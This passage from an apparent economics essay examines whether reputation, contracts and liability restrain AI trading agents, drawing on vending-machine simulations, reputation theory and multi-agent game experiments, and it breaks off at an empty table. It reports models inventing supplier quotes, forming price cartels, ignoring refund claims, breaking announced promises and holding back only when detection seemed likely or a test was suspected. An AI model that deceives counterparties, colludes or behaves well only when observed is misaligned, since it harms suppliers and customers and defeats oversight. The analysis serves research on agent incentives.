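A model that behaves well towards its rivals may still cheat its suppliers. Opus 5.5 no longer formed cartels as Opus 5 had, but it still invented quotes. The ranking in the table also doesn't hold in the Arena, where GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 despite a much lower solo balance.

### What the misconduct was worth

The models that did not lie to suppliers are at the top and the bottom of the table. This fits the sceptic's view that a commercial agent can prosper without cheating. But it does not show that cheating was unprofitable for the models that tried it, because the models differ in skill as well as honesty. GPT-6 Astra might have earned even more if it had invented a few quotes.

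The gain from refusing refunds is easier to estimate. Over six Arena games, Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If Opus 5 faced about as many claims as its rival, refusing them saved it roughly $108 a game, or 1.5% of its final balance. A business with real customers would risk losing far more in repeat sales. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring the refund emails would save money and computing effort and that there was no clear penalty.

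Lying to suppliers probably saved more money than avoiding refunds. On the sixth day of one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and had failed to get its supplier down to $1.00. It told a competing wholesaler that it currently paid $1.00, and the wholesaler matched that price. At 35 cents a can, the saving on about 300 cans equals what Opus 5 saved on refunds in a whole game. An honest request to the new wholesaler might have won part of the discount, but the saving recurs with every order for as long as the price holds.

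An owner who compares models on money alone has little reason to prefer the honest one. Astra's balance was $1,087 higher than GPT-6 Sol's, but using Astra for a simulated year cost $810 in fees, compared with $104 for GPT-6 Sol. After fees, the difference is $381, well within the margin of error of about $1,070 that Andon Labs gives for Astra's score.

None of the models earns close to what honest trading could. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's result. For now, an agent has much more to gain from finding better suppliers and keeping the machine full than from withholding refunds. That could change as agents improve, because once an agent trades about as well as anyone can, the remaining ways to raise its balance will include dishonest ones.

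### Agents that worried about being caught

Deterrence only works on an agent that holds back when it expects a penalty, and Opus 4.8 sometimes did. In one run it rejected a proposal to raise prices together because the plan was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs concluded that when this model refused to do something unethical, it seemed to fear the consequences rather than object on principle. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had attributed similar refusals to its commitment to ethics and integrity.

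This is encouraging for the sceptic. Opus 4.8 had considered what punishments the designers might have programmed into the simulation, and that possibility was enough to stop it, even though no penalty existed.

In another run, the same kind of reasoning led Opus 4.8 to coordinate prices instead. It considered whether a rival could report it for collusion and noted that agents had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, but decided that the rules did not clearly forbid price coordination. It raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and later warned a competitor who had cut prices that a price war would ruin the competitor first. An agent that holds back only because it expects a penalty will look for gaps in the rules and stop holding back once it learns that nobody reads the reports.

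Andon Labs found that Fable 5 lied and colluded but would not commit insurance fraud, even when the company tried to make it. Some of what it refused to do seemed less harmful than what it did. The company speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the conduct rather than how much harm it does. An inflated quote or a private agreement on prices is hard to spot, while a false insurance claim leaves a document that an insurer can check.

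If that is right, better detection would restrain such a model, as the expected-penalty calculation implies. But Fable 5 may also have refused because fraud is a familiar crime that Anthropic's training probably covered, while no one had trained it to recognise each way of misleading a wholesaler. In that case better detection would change nothing, and the model would need more training on the unfamiliar cases. Andon Labs' evidence does not show which explanation is correct, and a model's written reasoning does not always reveal what determined its choice.

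Agents lied before the final month, though knowing when the year would end could also have encouraged misconduct. Opus 5.5 invented its supplier's prices on day 6 and again on day 200, and Grok 4.7 told its lie about the $2.45 price on day 303. On day 6, with almost the whole year's trade ahead, Opus 5.5 had a great deal to lose if suppliers shared information with each other. It presumably lied because it did not expect them to.

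### Whether the models were only playing a game

Two objections could make these results irrelevant to real commerce. The first is that an agent told to do whatever it takes might reasonably conclude that its principal has authorised ruthless tactics, just as players of the board game Diplomacy accept that others will lie to them. In at least some Arena games, the prompt also threatened to shut down agents that earned too little, according to *Andon Labs*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview.

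Deception is fair in the board game Diplomacy because all the players have agreed to it, but the simulated wholesalers and customers had not. Many people told by a manager to do whatever it takes would still pay a valid refund. The models also interpreted the same goal differently. GPT-5.5 refunded everyone and Astra never lied, so the instruction alone does not produce misconduct. Real principals will also give instructions like this one. The user Kolt imagines, who sets a target of $1 million, leaves at least as much unsaid.

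The objection still has some force, because a more careful prompt might have prevented much of what Andon Labs saw. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, an experiment on AI systems that manage other AI systems, in which a clear instruction not to use coercion reduced the worst behaviour across the models tested. A firm could add "make no false claims to suppliers" to its agent's instructions at no cost, but whether it will depends on whether such claims hurt the firm.

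The other objection is that the models suspected they were in a simulation. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 was also often aware that it was in a simulation. A model that believes nobody is real may treat lying to a supplier as part of solving a puzzle, but it might be honest with a real person.

Fable 5's refusal to commit insurance fraud suggests that believing it was in a simulation does not fully explain its behavior. If the model had thought that nothing in the simulation mattered, it would have had no reason to rule out that one offence. It also called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". So it did not consistently believe that the setting excused its conduct. Andon Labs thinks the model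 wanted the rewards of bad conduct without having to regard itself as bad, and used the simulation as one of several excuses.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 turned down one cartel because it worried about what the designers had built into the test, and an agent that feels unobserved in a real market would not have that worry. Moreover, a commercial agent sees emails, prices and account balances, which look much the same whether or not there are people behind them, so an agent willing to cheat customers it thinks are simulated will sometimes cheat real ones.

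On balance, the tests are good evidence that current models will lie to suppliers and withhold refunds when they are given a profit goal and there is no apparent penalty, but weak evidence of how often they would do so in a real business.

### The shops with real customers

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses, beginning with a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* how this experiment, which Anthropic called Project Vend, led to AI-run stores and cafés within about a year. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had installed seven machines in the offices of AI firms and related businesses by August 2025, and more than 500 people had spent a total of over $14,000 at them. The agents chose the stock, suppliers and prices, and customers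 could request special orders from them on Slack, an office messaging service.

Customers caused more problems for these agents than the agents caused for them. Anthropic's employees persuaded the first agent to hand out discount codes and free goods. In December 2025, Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal gave an agent $1,000 to start a kiosk in the newspaper's offices, with a second agent as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the kiosk agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

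Luna, the agent that signed its own lease, runs a San Francisco shop where customers have to phone it to complete a purchase. An employee told Sources that the most consistent thing customers do is haggle and ask for discounts. She also said that Luna had interviewed her by phone and mentioned only towards the end that it was an AI, which she found jarring.

The simulations in which agents seemed ruthless are not fairly comparable to the real deployments in which they seemed gullible. The early office machines ran on older models, and their customers included many people who work on AI and enjoy finding its weak points. Project Vend did better in a later phase, after its operators introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and new roles. They made all these changes at once, as IntuitionLabs notes, so nobody can tell which helped. Misconduct is also harder to spot outside a simulation,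 because the people checking for an invented quote do not control both sides of the negotiation.

The real shops reveal an obstacle that the simulation leaves out, because customers in Stockholm punished an agent and the punishment had no effect. Andon Labs runs a café there managed by an agent named Mona. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that Mona noticed in the summer that unsold pastries were going to waste and stopped ordering fresh food, keeping only a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball that does not spoil. At lunchtime, office workers and families found the display empty and left, some vowing never to return. They could have complained to Mona on a wall telephone, but it only repeated the opening hours. By November, after five months, the café had still not made a profit or brought back the pastries.

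## Reputation, and what happens when a seller can start again under a new name

Customers who walked out of the Stockholm café had no other way to punish Mona, and their leaving changed nothing. Losing customers restrains a seller only if it was earning something from them that it wants to keep. In the early 1980s economists worked out how large those earnings have to be. They assumed that a seller who had lost its reputation could not start again under a new name, but a seller that is software often can.

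### Why an honest seller has to charge more

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market without courts, where sellers do not value honesty for its own sake. Before they pay, buyers can rule out the very worst goods but cannot otherwise judge quality. Buyers tell one another everything, so a seller who cheats one of them loses them all.

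Klein and Leffler found that even if every buyer hears when a seller cheats, sellers won't stay honest once competition has pushed prices down to cost, because they have no profit to lose. Buyers who understand this expect the worst quality and won't pay for anything better.

Sellers therefore supply good products only if buyers pay more than those products cost to make. The extra amount, which Klein and Leffler compared to "protection money", gives the seller an income that it loses if it cheats. Buyers also have reason to distrust a low price, because a seller who earns less than this extra amount has too little to lose by cheating.

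High prices attract rivals, who cannot win customers by undercutting because a lower price would put buyers off. Instead they spend money on things that would be worthless without the firm's name, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one particular shop. This continues until the extra profit is no more than a normal return on the money already spent. That money works as collateral, because the firm can recover it only by staying in business. On this view, heavy advertising can reassure buyers even if it contains no information about the product. An agent that sells through a rented server and a template web page has spent almost nothing, so it has little collateral of this kind.

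Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived the size of the premium. Let c be the cost of a good item, c₀ the cost of the worst item that the seller could pass off as good, and r the interest rate over the time buyers take to find out. The lowest price at which the seller stays honest is

p = c + r(c − c₀).

This gives the laptop firm the same $2.11 premium as before, if a sound battery costs $40 more than a worn one and buyers notice the difference after a month.

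The working paper behind the article, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), extends the formula to cases where buyers detect cheating more slowly or less reliably. If buyers need six months to discover a worn battery, the premium rises to about $14. If they find out after a month, but only one time in ten, it rises to about $21. A minimum quality standard lowers the premium because it limits how much a seller can save by cheating. If a marketplace banned the most worn batteries, so that cheating saved $20 instead of $40, each of these premiums would halve. Buyers who want good laptops would benefit, but those content with a cheap one with a worn battery would lose that option.

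Even with a premium, a delay between good work and its reward weakens a seller's incentive to provide quality. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that a seller who chooses its quality once and for all will choose lower quality than it would if buyers could see quality immediately.

Buyers also have to be willing to pay the premium. A shopping agent told to find the lowest price would not pay an extra $21, and would send its user to the seller with the least to lose. The buyer agents in the simulation by Bansal and colleagues would often choose that seller by chance, because they mostly took the first offer they received.

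### What sellers have lost when buyers found out

On eBay, buyers leave feedback that later buyers can read. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, compiled a panel of sellers' histories and found that sellers' weekly sales growth fell from 5% to minus 8% after their first negative comment. Over ten weeks, a shop that started with 100 sales a week would have about 163 a week at the first rate and about 43 at the second.

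Later negative comments arrived 25% faster and did far less damage. A seller therefore seems to have less reason to avoid negative feedback once it has already received some. Sellers with low reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving they received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. Some may have been exploiting a name they had already decided to abandon, while others may have been failing businesses that could no longer send out orders on time.

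An earlier version of the study, Cabral and Hortacsu (2004), noted that sellers who leave with a bad record may come back under a new identity. If they do, the collapse in sales on the old account overstates what the owner lost. Sellers could also build a reputation by collecting favourable feedback on small purchases before they began selling. This takes a person a lot of time, but an AI agent could do it unattended.

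Large companies find it harder to escape their losses. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 firms that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm. The reputational loss, defined as the expected fall in the value of future cash flows because of lower sales and higher contracting and financing costs, was more than 7.5 times all the legal penalties combined. For each dollar by which a firm had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the misrepresentation was revealed. In a University of Washington announcement, Karpoff attributed the largest losses to departing customers and more expensive finance.

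This is good evidence that misconduct can cost a firm more in lost reputation than in legal penalties. But the sample includes only firms that investigators caught, so it cannot show how many others escaped. If a firm gained the whole inflated dollar whenever it went undetected, the reported losses would deter it only if the chance of detection was at least one in four.

These firms also had to keep dealing with the people they had misled, because a listed company needs investors and lenders year after year and cannot easily return to the stock market under a different name. Neither constraint applies to an agent that uses a free account to lie to a wholesaler it will never deal with again.

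### The price of cheap names

Klein and Leffler assume, in a footnote, that a firm whose customers have left cannot start again in the same industry under a new name. Without that assumption, a seller caught cheating can return as a newcomer, and buyers cannot treat it any worse than they treat other newcomers. If they treat newcomers generously, the seller loses very little by cheating.

Gatta and colleagues build on a 2001 article by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick on the social cost of "cheap pseudonyms". Buyers cannot distinguish a cheat who has returned under a new name from an honest beginner, so they can deter the cheat only by distrusting both. Because of other sellers' misconduct, the honest beginner gets lower prices or fewer orders until it has built up a record.

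Shapiro's theory gives a rough estimate of what a new seller pays to build a reputation. A new laptop firm has to sell good laptops at the price of worn ones until buyers have seen what it delivers. If it sells 100 laptops in the first month and loses $40 on each, it loses $4,000. Afterwards it earns the premium of $2.11 a laptop, and that income has a present value of $4,000, so the firm breaks even. If buyers paid newcomers more than the price of a worn laptop, a cheat could sell worn laptops for a month, leave, and start again under a new name. The initial loss keeps such sellers out, but it also keeps out honest sellers that don't have $4,000 to lose.

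AI agents make this problem worse in two ways. An owner can create new sellers automatically, so returning cheats may make up a larger share of the newcomers buyers meet, which gives buyers reason to demand more of every newcomer. An owner can also run several agents at once, each building up good reviews. After cheating under one name, the owner can continue under another that is already established, without starting again as a newcomer. Gatta and colleagues mention this possibility, but their calculations cover only a single identity.

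### When a better reputation makes fraud more tempting

In the model by Gatta and colleagues, an agent's reputation has two parts, each scored from 0 to 1. The level, F, measures how well clients rate the agent. The maturity, M, measures how much evidence supports that rating, with recent evidence counting most. Together they determine v, the volume of money or work that clients entrust to the agent in one period, so a perfect score from three clients attracts less business than the same score from three thousand.

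If the agent behaves honestly, it earns a fee on that volume and pays the cost of doing the work. If it cheats, it takes part of the volume immediately but has to rebuild its business from a worse position. The example below uses invented figures for an agent that buys stock for small shops with money they send in advance.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | money entrusted to the agent each month | varies |
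| f | honest fee, as a share of v | 5% |
| θ | share of v that the agent could take | 30% |
| κR | cost of starting again | $500 |
| κS | stake, as a share of v | 0 or 20% |
| a | monthly cost of locking up each dollar of stake | 2% |

Suppose first that the agent looks only one month ahead and has deposited no stake. Theft brings in 0.30v − 500 and honest work brings in 0.05v, so theft is more profitable if v exceeds $2,000. An agent entrusted with $1,000 would lose $200 by stealing. With $10,000, it would make $2,500 by stealing and $500 by working honestly. Clients who respond to excellent reviews by sending more money can therefore make stealing more profitable than honest work.

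A stake reduces the profit from theft. Under the one-month condition that Gatta and colleagues derive, theft wins if

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)] × v > κR.

The term (1 − a) appears because an honest agent also loses the use of the money it stakes. With a 20% stake, the bracket falls from 0.25 to 0.054, and the threshold rises from $2,000 to about $9,260. A stake of about 25.5% would make theft the worse choice at any volume. The condition leaves out the cost of doing the work honestly, so the real thresholds would be somewhat lower.

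It also assumes that a thief always forfeits its stake. Somebody has to decide whether a theft occurred, and clients may not be able to prove it. If they can prove only half of thefts, the 20% stake raises the threshold to about $3,250 instead of $9,260.

#### Counting the months that follow

Looking only one month ahead exaggerates the temptation, because it ignores the fees the agent would earn later. A better reputation raises both the amount the agent could steal today and the value of its future fees. Gatta and colleagues ask which grows faster.

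They find that when reputations change very slowly, honest work without a stake is worth fv/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. Temptation then rises with reputation if θ is greater than f/(1 − δ), meaning the agent can steal more from each dollar of monthly volume than it could ever earn from it in fees. In the example, this happens if δ is below about 0.83, which corresponds to an agent that expects to trade for less than six months.

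With a discount factor of 0.95, each dollar of monthly volume is worth a dollar in fees and 30 cents in theft, so the agent becomes more trustworthy as its reputation grows. With a discount factor of 0.80, the fees are worth only 25 cents, less than the theft. If a new name would attract $100 a month, theft then pays once the established name attracts more than about $9,600 a month. A successful agent could be in this position if its owner plans to replace it in a few months.

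This limiting case assumes that the new name never grows, which may overstate the cost of theft. Suppose instead that the discount factor is 0.95, the agent handles $10,000 a month, and a new name earns nothing for a few months before it reaches the same volume. Theft brings in $2,500 after the cost of starting again. If the new name takes four months to recover, the lost fees are worth about $2,260, so theft is more profitable than honesty. If it takes five months, they are worth about $2,650, and theft is no longer worthwhile. A spare identity with good reviews could shorten the recovery enough to make theft profitable even when the discount factor is high.

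#### Why a damaged name can be worth keeping

Gatta and colleagues find that forcing a cheating seller to start again usually deters it more than letting it continue under its old name. If it keeps that name, a long record of good reviews can outweigh a theft.

In their numerical work, volume is the square root of F × M, where F is the agent's score and M is the maturity of its record. If one very bad rating counts for a tenth of the new score, an agent with a score of 0.90 and a fully mature record drops to 0.81, and its volume falls by only about 5%. A new identity starts with 0.01 for both F and M, so its volume is about 99% lower than the established agent's original volume. A marketplace that only averages a theft into thousands of good ratings therefore does little to punish the agent that stole.

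An agent that can change its name will keep the old one if it still attracts more business than a new one would, and abandon it otherwise. The marketplace therefore has to make sure that serious misconduct destroys the value of the old record and that a new record takes a long time to build. Making new records slow to build also hurts honest beginners.

#### What a stake costs

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, generally with 70% of the volume open to theft and a fee of 6%. In one set of results, with a discount factor of 0.9 and slowly changing reputations, having no stake meant that temptation rose with reputation and some agents did best by cheating. As the stake rose in steps to 30%, temptation began to fall with reputation instead, and eventually no agent did best by cheating, whatever its reputation. When reputations changed faster, the simple threshold became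 inaccurate, and a better reputation could increase temptation for some agents and reduce it for others.

The disadvantage of stakes is that an honest agent pays for its deposit every month, while a thief loses the deposit once. At a cost of 2% a month and a discount factor of 0.95, keeping a dollar locked up forever costs an honest agent 40 cents in present value. If the monthly cost were above 5%, the honest agent would lose more than the dollar the thief forfeits. A larger stake could then make cheating relatively more attractive to an agent with a high volume. In the slow-changing case, a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as the agent's fees exceed the cost of the stake. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens when the fees don't exceed that cost.

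Stakes can also make honest agents work less carefully. An agent improves its service to attract more business, but a stake reduces the profit from each extra dollar of business. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. They suggest reducing its cost by paying interest on it, or by accepting assets that have few other uses. But an agent may not mind losing an asset it has no other use for.

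The model is a theory of incentives that nobody has yet tested on data from real agent markets. It best describes an agent that disappears with its clients' deposits, because everyone notices that. It applies less well to an agent that calls a worn battery nearly new, because most victims never complain and neither the agent's reputation nor its stake is at much risk.

### A registry entry is not an accountable owner

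How hard it is to start again depends on what connects the agent to a person or firm. On many large marketplaces, a banned seller needs new payment details or business documents as well as a new name.

On a public blockchain, by contrast, anybody can usually create an identity for very little money. In August 2025 developers proposed a standard called ERC-8004 for agents on Ethereum, one of the largest public blockchains. It consists of three public registries:

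- The Identity Registry gives each agent a unique digital token, which records the blockchain address that controls the agent and links to a description of what it can do.
- The Reputation Registry lets clients attach feedback to that identity. The standard does not prescribe how to combine the feedback into a score, so two marketplaces can rate the same agent differently.
- The Validation Registry stores additional evidence, such as a cryptographic proof or a hardware-backed statement about how the agent runs.

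Two other standards handle payments. With x402, software can pay for data or services over the web. Under ERC-8183, a client deposits the payment for a job, and an evaluator decides whether the agent receives it or the client gets it back. Holding the payment until then reduces what the agent can steal, provided the evaluator is honest and can judge the work.

Gatta and colleagues distinguish protocol identity from economic identity and say that ERC-8004 provides only the first. A buyer can check that an agent has the same registered identity as last month and read its feedback, but can't tell from the entry who holds the key to the controlling address or how many other agents that person runs. The registered identity is also a transferable token, so someone planning a fraud could buy an agent together with its good record. After the fraud, the bad feedback stays on the blockchain, but it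 is attached to a token that the owner no longer needs.

The registries are still useful to buyers, who can insist on a long record or on proof that the agent runs particular software. But buyers cannot make the owner pay for misconduct if they cannot find out who the owner is.

Business registration comes closer, because it normally connects the agent to named people and an address. But the same people can dissolve one company and register another. If forming a company costs $500, the restart cost in the example is $500, which deters a one-month thief only up to a volume of $2,000. To protect clients who entrust $10,000, the cost would have to be $2,500. If this were a registration fee, every honest newcomer would have to pay it too.

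A verified human owner is harder to replace, because someone who has lost a good name cannot become a different person, although they may persuade a friend to register in their place. Verification also costs an honest beginner much less than a $2,500 fee, since they only have to prove an identity they already have. Marketplaces could then be more generous to newcomers, because they would recognise a returning cheat. This works only if the marketplace bans the owner rather than the account, and it requires people to give up the anonymity that attracts some of them to blockchains.

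### Can the developer's brand fill the gap?

A small shop's agent may have no reputation of its own, but it probably runs on a well-known company's model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have far more future income to protect than a laptop seller. If buyers held them responsible for what their models do, a valuable reputation might be at stake even when the agent is anonymous.

Reputation can restrain the developers of AI sellers only if buyers know which model they dealt with. Klein and Leffler point out that if buyers cannot identify the producer, the whole industry bears part of the lost sales when one firm lowers its quality. Someone who receives a worn battery may know the name of the shop, but probably not which model wrote the listing. If they decide to avoid AI sellers in general, all developers share the loss, and each has only a weak reason to prevent another false listing. Even a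 buyer who knows the model may blame the wrong party, because the same model can describe batteries accurately for one firm and falsely for another that instructed it differently.

The developer's paying customer is usually the firm that deploys the agent. A firm whose agent wins a discount by citing an invented quote has no reason to complain and may recommend the model to others. A developer can therefore have an excellent reputation among its customers even if its agent cheats the people it deals with on their behalf.

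Franchises face a similar problem, because one bad restaurant harms the name of the whole chain. Klein and Leffler describe a common solution, in which the chain controls the land and the restaurant's operator pays for the fixtures. If the chain expels the operator, the operator loses that investment. A model developer can also cut off a firm that misuses its model, but the firm usually loses little investment and can often switch to a rival's model. If anyone can download the model, the developer cannot cut the firm off.

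The brand should matter more when the developer offers the agent under its own name, as Meta does with Muse. A user who discovers that Muse recommended a bad deal knows which company to blame. Meta's other products could in principle guarantee Muse's honesty, because the user might abandon those too. In a later paper on umbrella branding, as this practice is known, Rasmusen (2012) argues that a firm can extend its reputation from one product to others only if it has a monopoly on at least one. That fits Klein and Leffler's theory, in which competition leaves a firm with just enough profit on each product to keep the firm honest about that product, and none left over to guarantee another. A developer in a price war with several close rivals may therefore be unable to use its other products to guarantee its agent's honesty.

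Publicity could still make developers act. Opus 5 joined price cartels and Opus 5.5 rejected them. A developer protecting its reputation would want that change, although Anthropic may have had other reasons for it. But Opus 5.5 still invented quotes, and a supplier who believes an invented quote won't know to report it to the press or to Anthropic.

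## Experiments that compare reputation, contracts and liability among AI agents

The vending-machine tests show how agents behave when lying carries no penalty. In 2026 several research groups gave agents the same goal under different rules, so they could attribute changes in conduct to the rules. Most of these experiments are small games whose payoffs the researchers wrote into the agents' instructions.

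### What an agent's word is worth

If agents usually kept their promises, trade would need little enforcement. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six standard games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted, with nothing binding it to the announcement. They ran 20 trials of each set-up, using GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

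None of the models was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude kept every announcement in a game that rewards the whole group according to its laziest member, but broke 62% of them in a game where one player has to volunteer to make a sacrifice for everyone's benefit. GPT-5.2 broke between 15% and 97%, depending on the game, and Llama between 10% and 99%. In the games with the most broken announcements, the agents had already privately planned more than 90% of the breaches. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteer game, where it had planned only 4.5% of its breaches and seems mostly to have changed its mind after reading the others' announcements.

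Planned breaches mildly support the sceptic, because an agent that plans to break its word could also take a penalty into account. But the models wrote these plans on request, and the researchers asked separately what each model intended to do and what it intended to announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion study of single-round games, found that nine models broke public promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average. In most of those cases, the model's written reasoning showed no awareness that it was breaking a promise.

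A broken promise can also be harmless. In a game where five diners split the bill, the Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left all five better off. The GPT-5.2 agents broke their promises about as often, but they all ordered the expensive dish and earned a third less.

In groups that mixed models, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as empty talk, and the resulting differences in earnings lasted for all ten rounds. A firm that tests its agent only against copies of the same agent would not discover these differences.

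### Buyers who look only at the price

Credence goods, such as repairs, are a hard case for reputation. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) built a market for such goods using GPT-5.1 agents, copying a well-known experiment with human subjects.

Four experts compete for four customers. Each customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert $2 and cures only small problems, while an expensive one costs $6 and cures both. A cure is worth $10 to the customer, and a customer who stays away gets $1.60. Experts can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, giving the expensive treatment for a small one, or giving the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one.

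Erlei and Meub compared three sets of rules: no restrictions on experts, a requirement to charge the price of the treatment they gave (verifiability), and a requirement to cure the customer's problem (liability). They also varied the experts' instructions. Some experts were given no objective, and others were told to maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness, or maximise the combined payoff of expert and customer. They ran each combination of rules and instructions in 50 one-shot markets.

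With no rules, the market collapsed for every type of expert except those instructed to maximise the combined payoff, which charged so little that customers still came. Under verifiability, customers came to two of the four types. Under liability, all customers took part, whatever the experts' instructions.

But liability did not prevent overcharging. Self-interested experts set both prices at about $8, although in theory competition should have pushed the price down to $5. At $8, a cured customer kept $2, only 40 cents more than if it had stayed away. The expert kept about $4 on average if it chose the cheapest treatment that worked.

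#### Sixteen rounds with the same experts

Erlei and Meub then ran 15 markets of 16 rounds for each combination, but left out liability, which had already stopped customers from staying away. Prices fell, and by the fourth round almost every customer was trading. Self-interested experts still cheated, giving the cheap treatment to nearly every customer with a big problem.

In half of these markets, customers could recognise an expert they had dealt with before. This did not make the self-interested experts more honest, and customers together earned $55 over the 16 rounds, compared with $160 when the experts were anonymous. They would have earned about $102 by staying out of the market. When the experts had no stated objective, customers earned more if they could recognise them ($184, compared with $103 if they couldn't), although the experts still under-treated 87% of big problems.

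Erlei and Meub attribute the problem to the customers' behavior. A customer could tell from its own payoff whether a treatment had worked, but it went back to experts who had cheated it as long as the price was low. An expert that cheats loses no future business if its customers return anyway.

The design also made reputation weak. Customers couldn't tell one another about their experiences, and everyone knew the game would end after round 16, which in theory is enough to remove the incentive for honesty from the start. But human experts still responded somewhat to reputation under the same design. When customers could recognise them, they under-treated 64% of big problems instead of 73%, and overcharging fell from 79% to 62%.

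Verifiability had opposite effects on people and agents. In anonymous markets, human traders achieved 13% of the possible gains without it and 34% with it. For agents with no stated objective, the share fell from 47% to 9%. A rule that has worked well for people therefore needs to be tested on agents before anyone relies on it among them.

In the repeated markets, the experts' instructions mattered more than any of the rules. In markets without rules, experts told to care only about fairness under-treated fewer than 5% of big problems. A profit-seeking owner would normally have little reason to give that instruction, because anonymous fair experts roughly broke even while self-interested ones earned $1.31 a round. Under verifiability, though, fair experts earned more than self-interested ones, $0.85 against $0.54 when anonymous and $1.15 against $0.85 when customers could recognise them.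 This is the study's best evidence that honesty can be profitable, although it comes from one model in one game.

### Why cooperation fell when partners changed

Under the calculation for repeated trade, a seller behaves well if it values future business enough. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on this reasoning in four social dilemmas, games where each player gains by being selfish but everyone is worse off if all of them are. In its prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

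Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played every possible match-up three times. They were told to maximise their own points, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions. The researchers scored the results from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates.

The average score was 0.07 in a single game with no further arrangement. It rose to 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. When players instead changed partners every round and could see each new partner's recent record, the average was 0.32. It fell to 0.23 when the record also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.

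With a fixed partner, the victim of a defection can punish it in the next round. When partners change, later partners have to punish defection and reward cooperation. The models did punish defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so an agent that had just cooperated would have gained by discarding its record.

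A player that punishes a cheat by defecting also damages its own record, because a stranger can't tell whether the defection was deserved without knowing what the other player had done earlier. The fuller record included that information but still made results worse, perhaps because models handle long histories badly.

The formula used earlier for the laptop firm gives a threshold discount factor of (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 0.5, for this prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9, and cooperation between fixed partners hardly changed. That fits the theory, since all these values are above the threshold. With changing partners, however, cooperation tended to be higher when another round was less likely, the reverse of what the calculation implies. The models apparently understood that cooperation could be in their interest, but they did not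 weigh future losses as deterrence by reputation requires.

### Contracts and mediators

Mediation scored 0.70 on average and contracts scored 0.80, both higher than repetition. A mediator in these games makes the decision for any player who delegates it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. For example, it might cooperate if all the players have delegated and defect otherwise. A contract is an agreement on automatic payments between the players. The agents proposed their own mediators and contracts and voted on them, and a contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

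Suppose a contract in the prisoner's dilemma makes anyone who defects against a cooperator give that player 2 points. Cooperating then earns 2 points whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1. An agent can see that cooperating is better without trusting its partner, reading a record or thinking about later rounds. This probably explains why contracts did better than repetition, where an agent has to give up points now in the hope that its partner will do the same later. Mediation can work equally well in theory, but the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate to the mediator.

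#### What happens as owners switch to better earners

Owners will tend to replace agents that earn little, which might favour ruthless ones. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal numbers of each model and letting the more successful ones spread over 1,000 steps. The score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 without any arrangement, as models that sometimes cooperated became less common. It rose to 0.99 or more under repetition, mediation and contracts. The researchers couldn't run the same calculation for reputation with changing partners.

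This supports the sceptic, because it suggests that competition among agents strengthens the effect of a rule that already makes cooperation profitable, and makes the absence of such a rule more harmful. But the simulation only selected among six existing models. It did not train any of them to exploit a badly written contract or return under a new name, and a stronger agent might find ways to do so.

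Tewolde and colleagues also warn that the same arrangements could help agents collude. Claude Opus 5 repeatedly broke its price truces with rival vending-machine operators, and an automatic penalty for undercutting could have made it keep them, at customers' expense.

#### A market in which contracts failed

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, reached a different result on contracts. They simulated 18 traders, all running DeepSeek-V3. Each trader makes one of three goods and needs the other two, and either side of an exchange can take the goods and deliver nothing. The researchers added 16 traders programmed to cheat, in three batches over 200 rounds. They measured how much the honest traders gained under eight conditions.

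| Arrangement | Cooperation score (Tewolde and colleagues) | Honest traders' total gain (Ng and Shen) |
|---|---|---|
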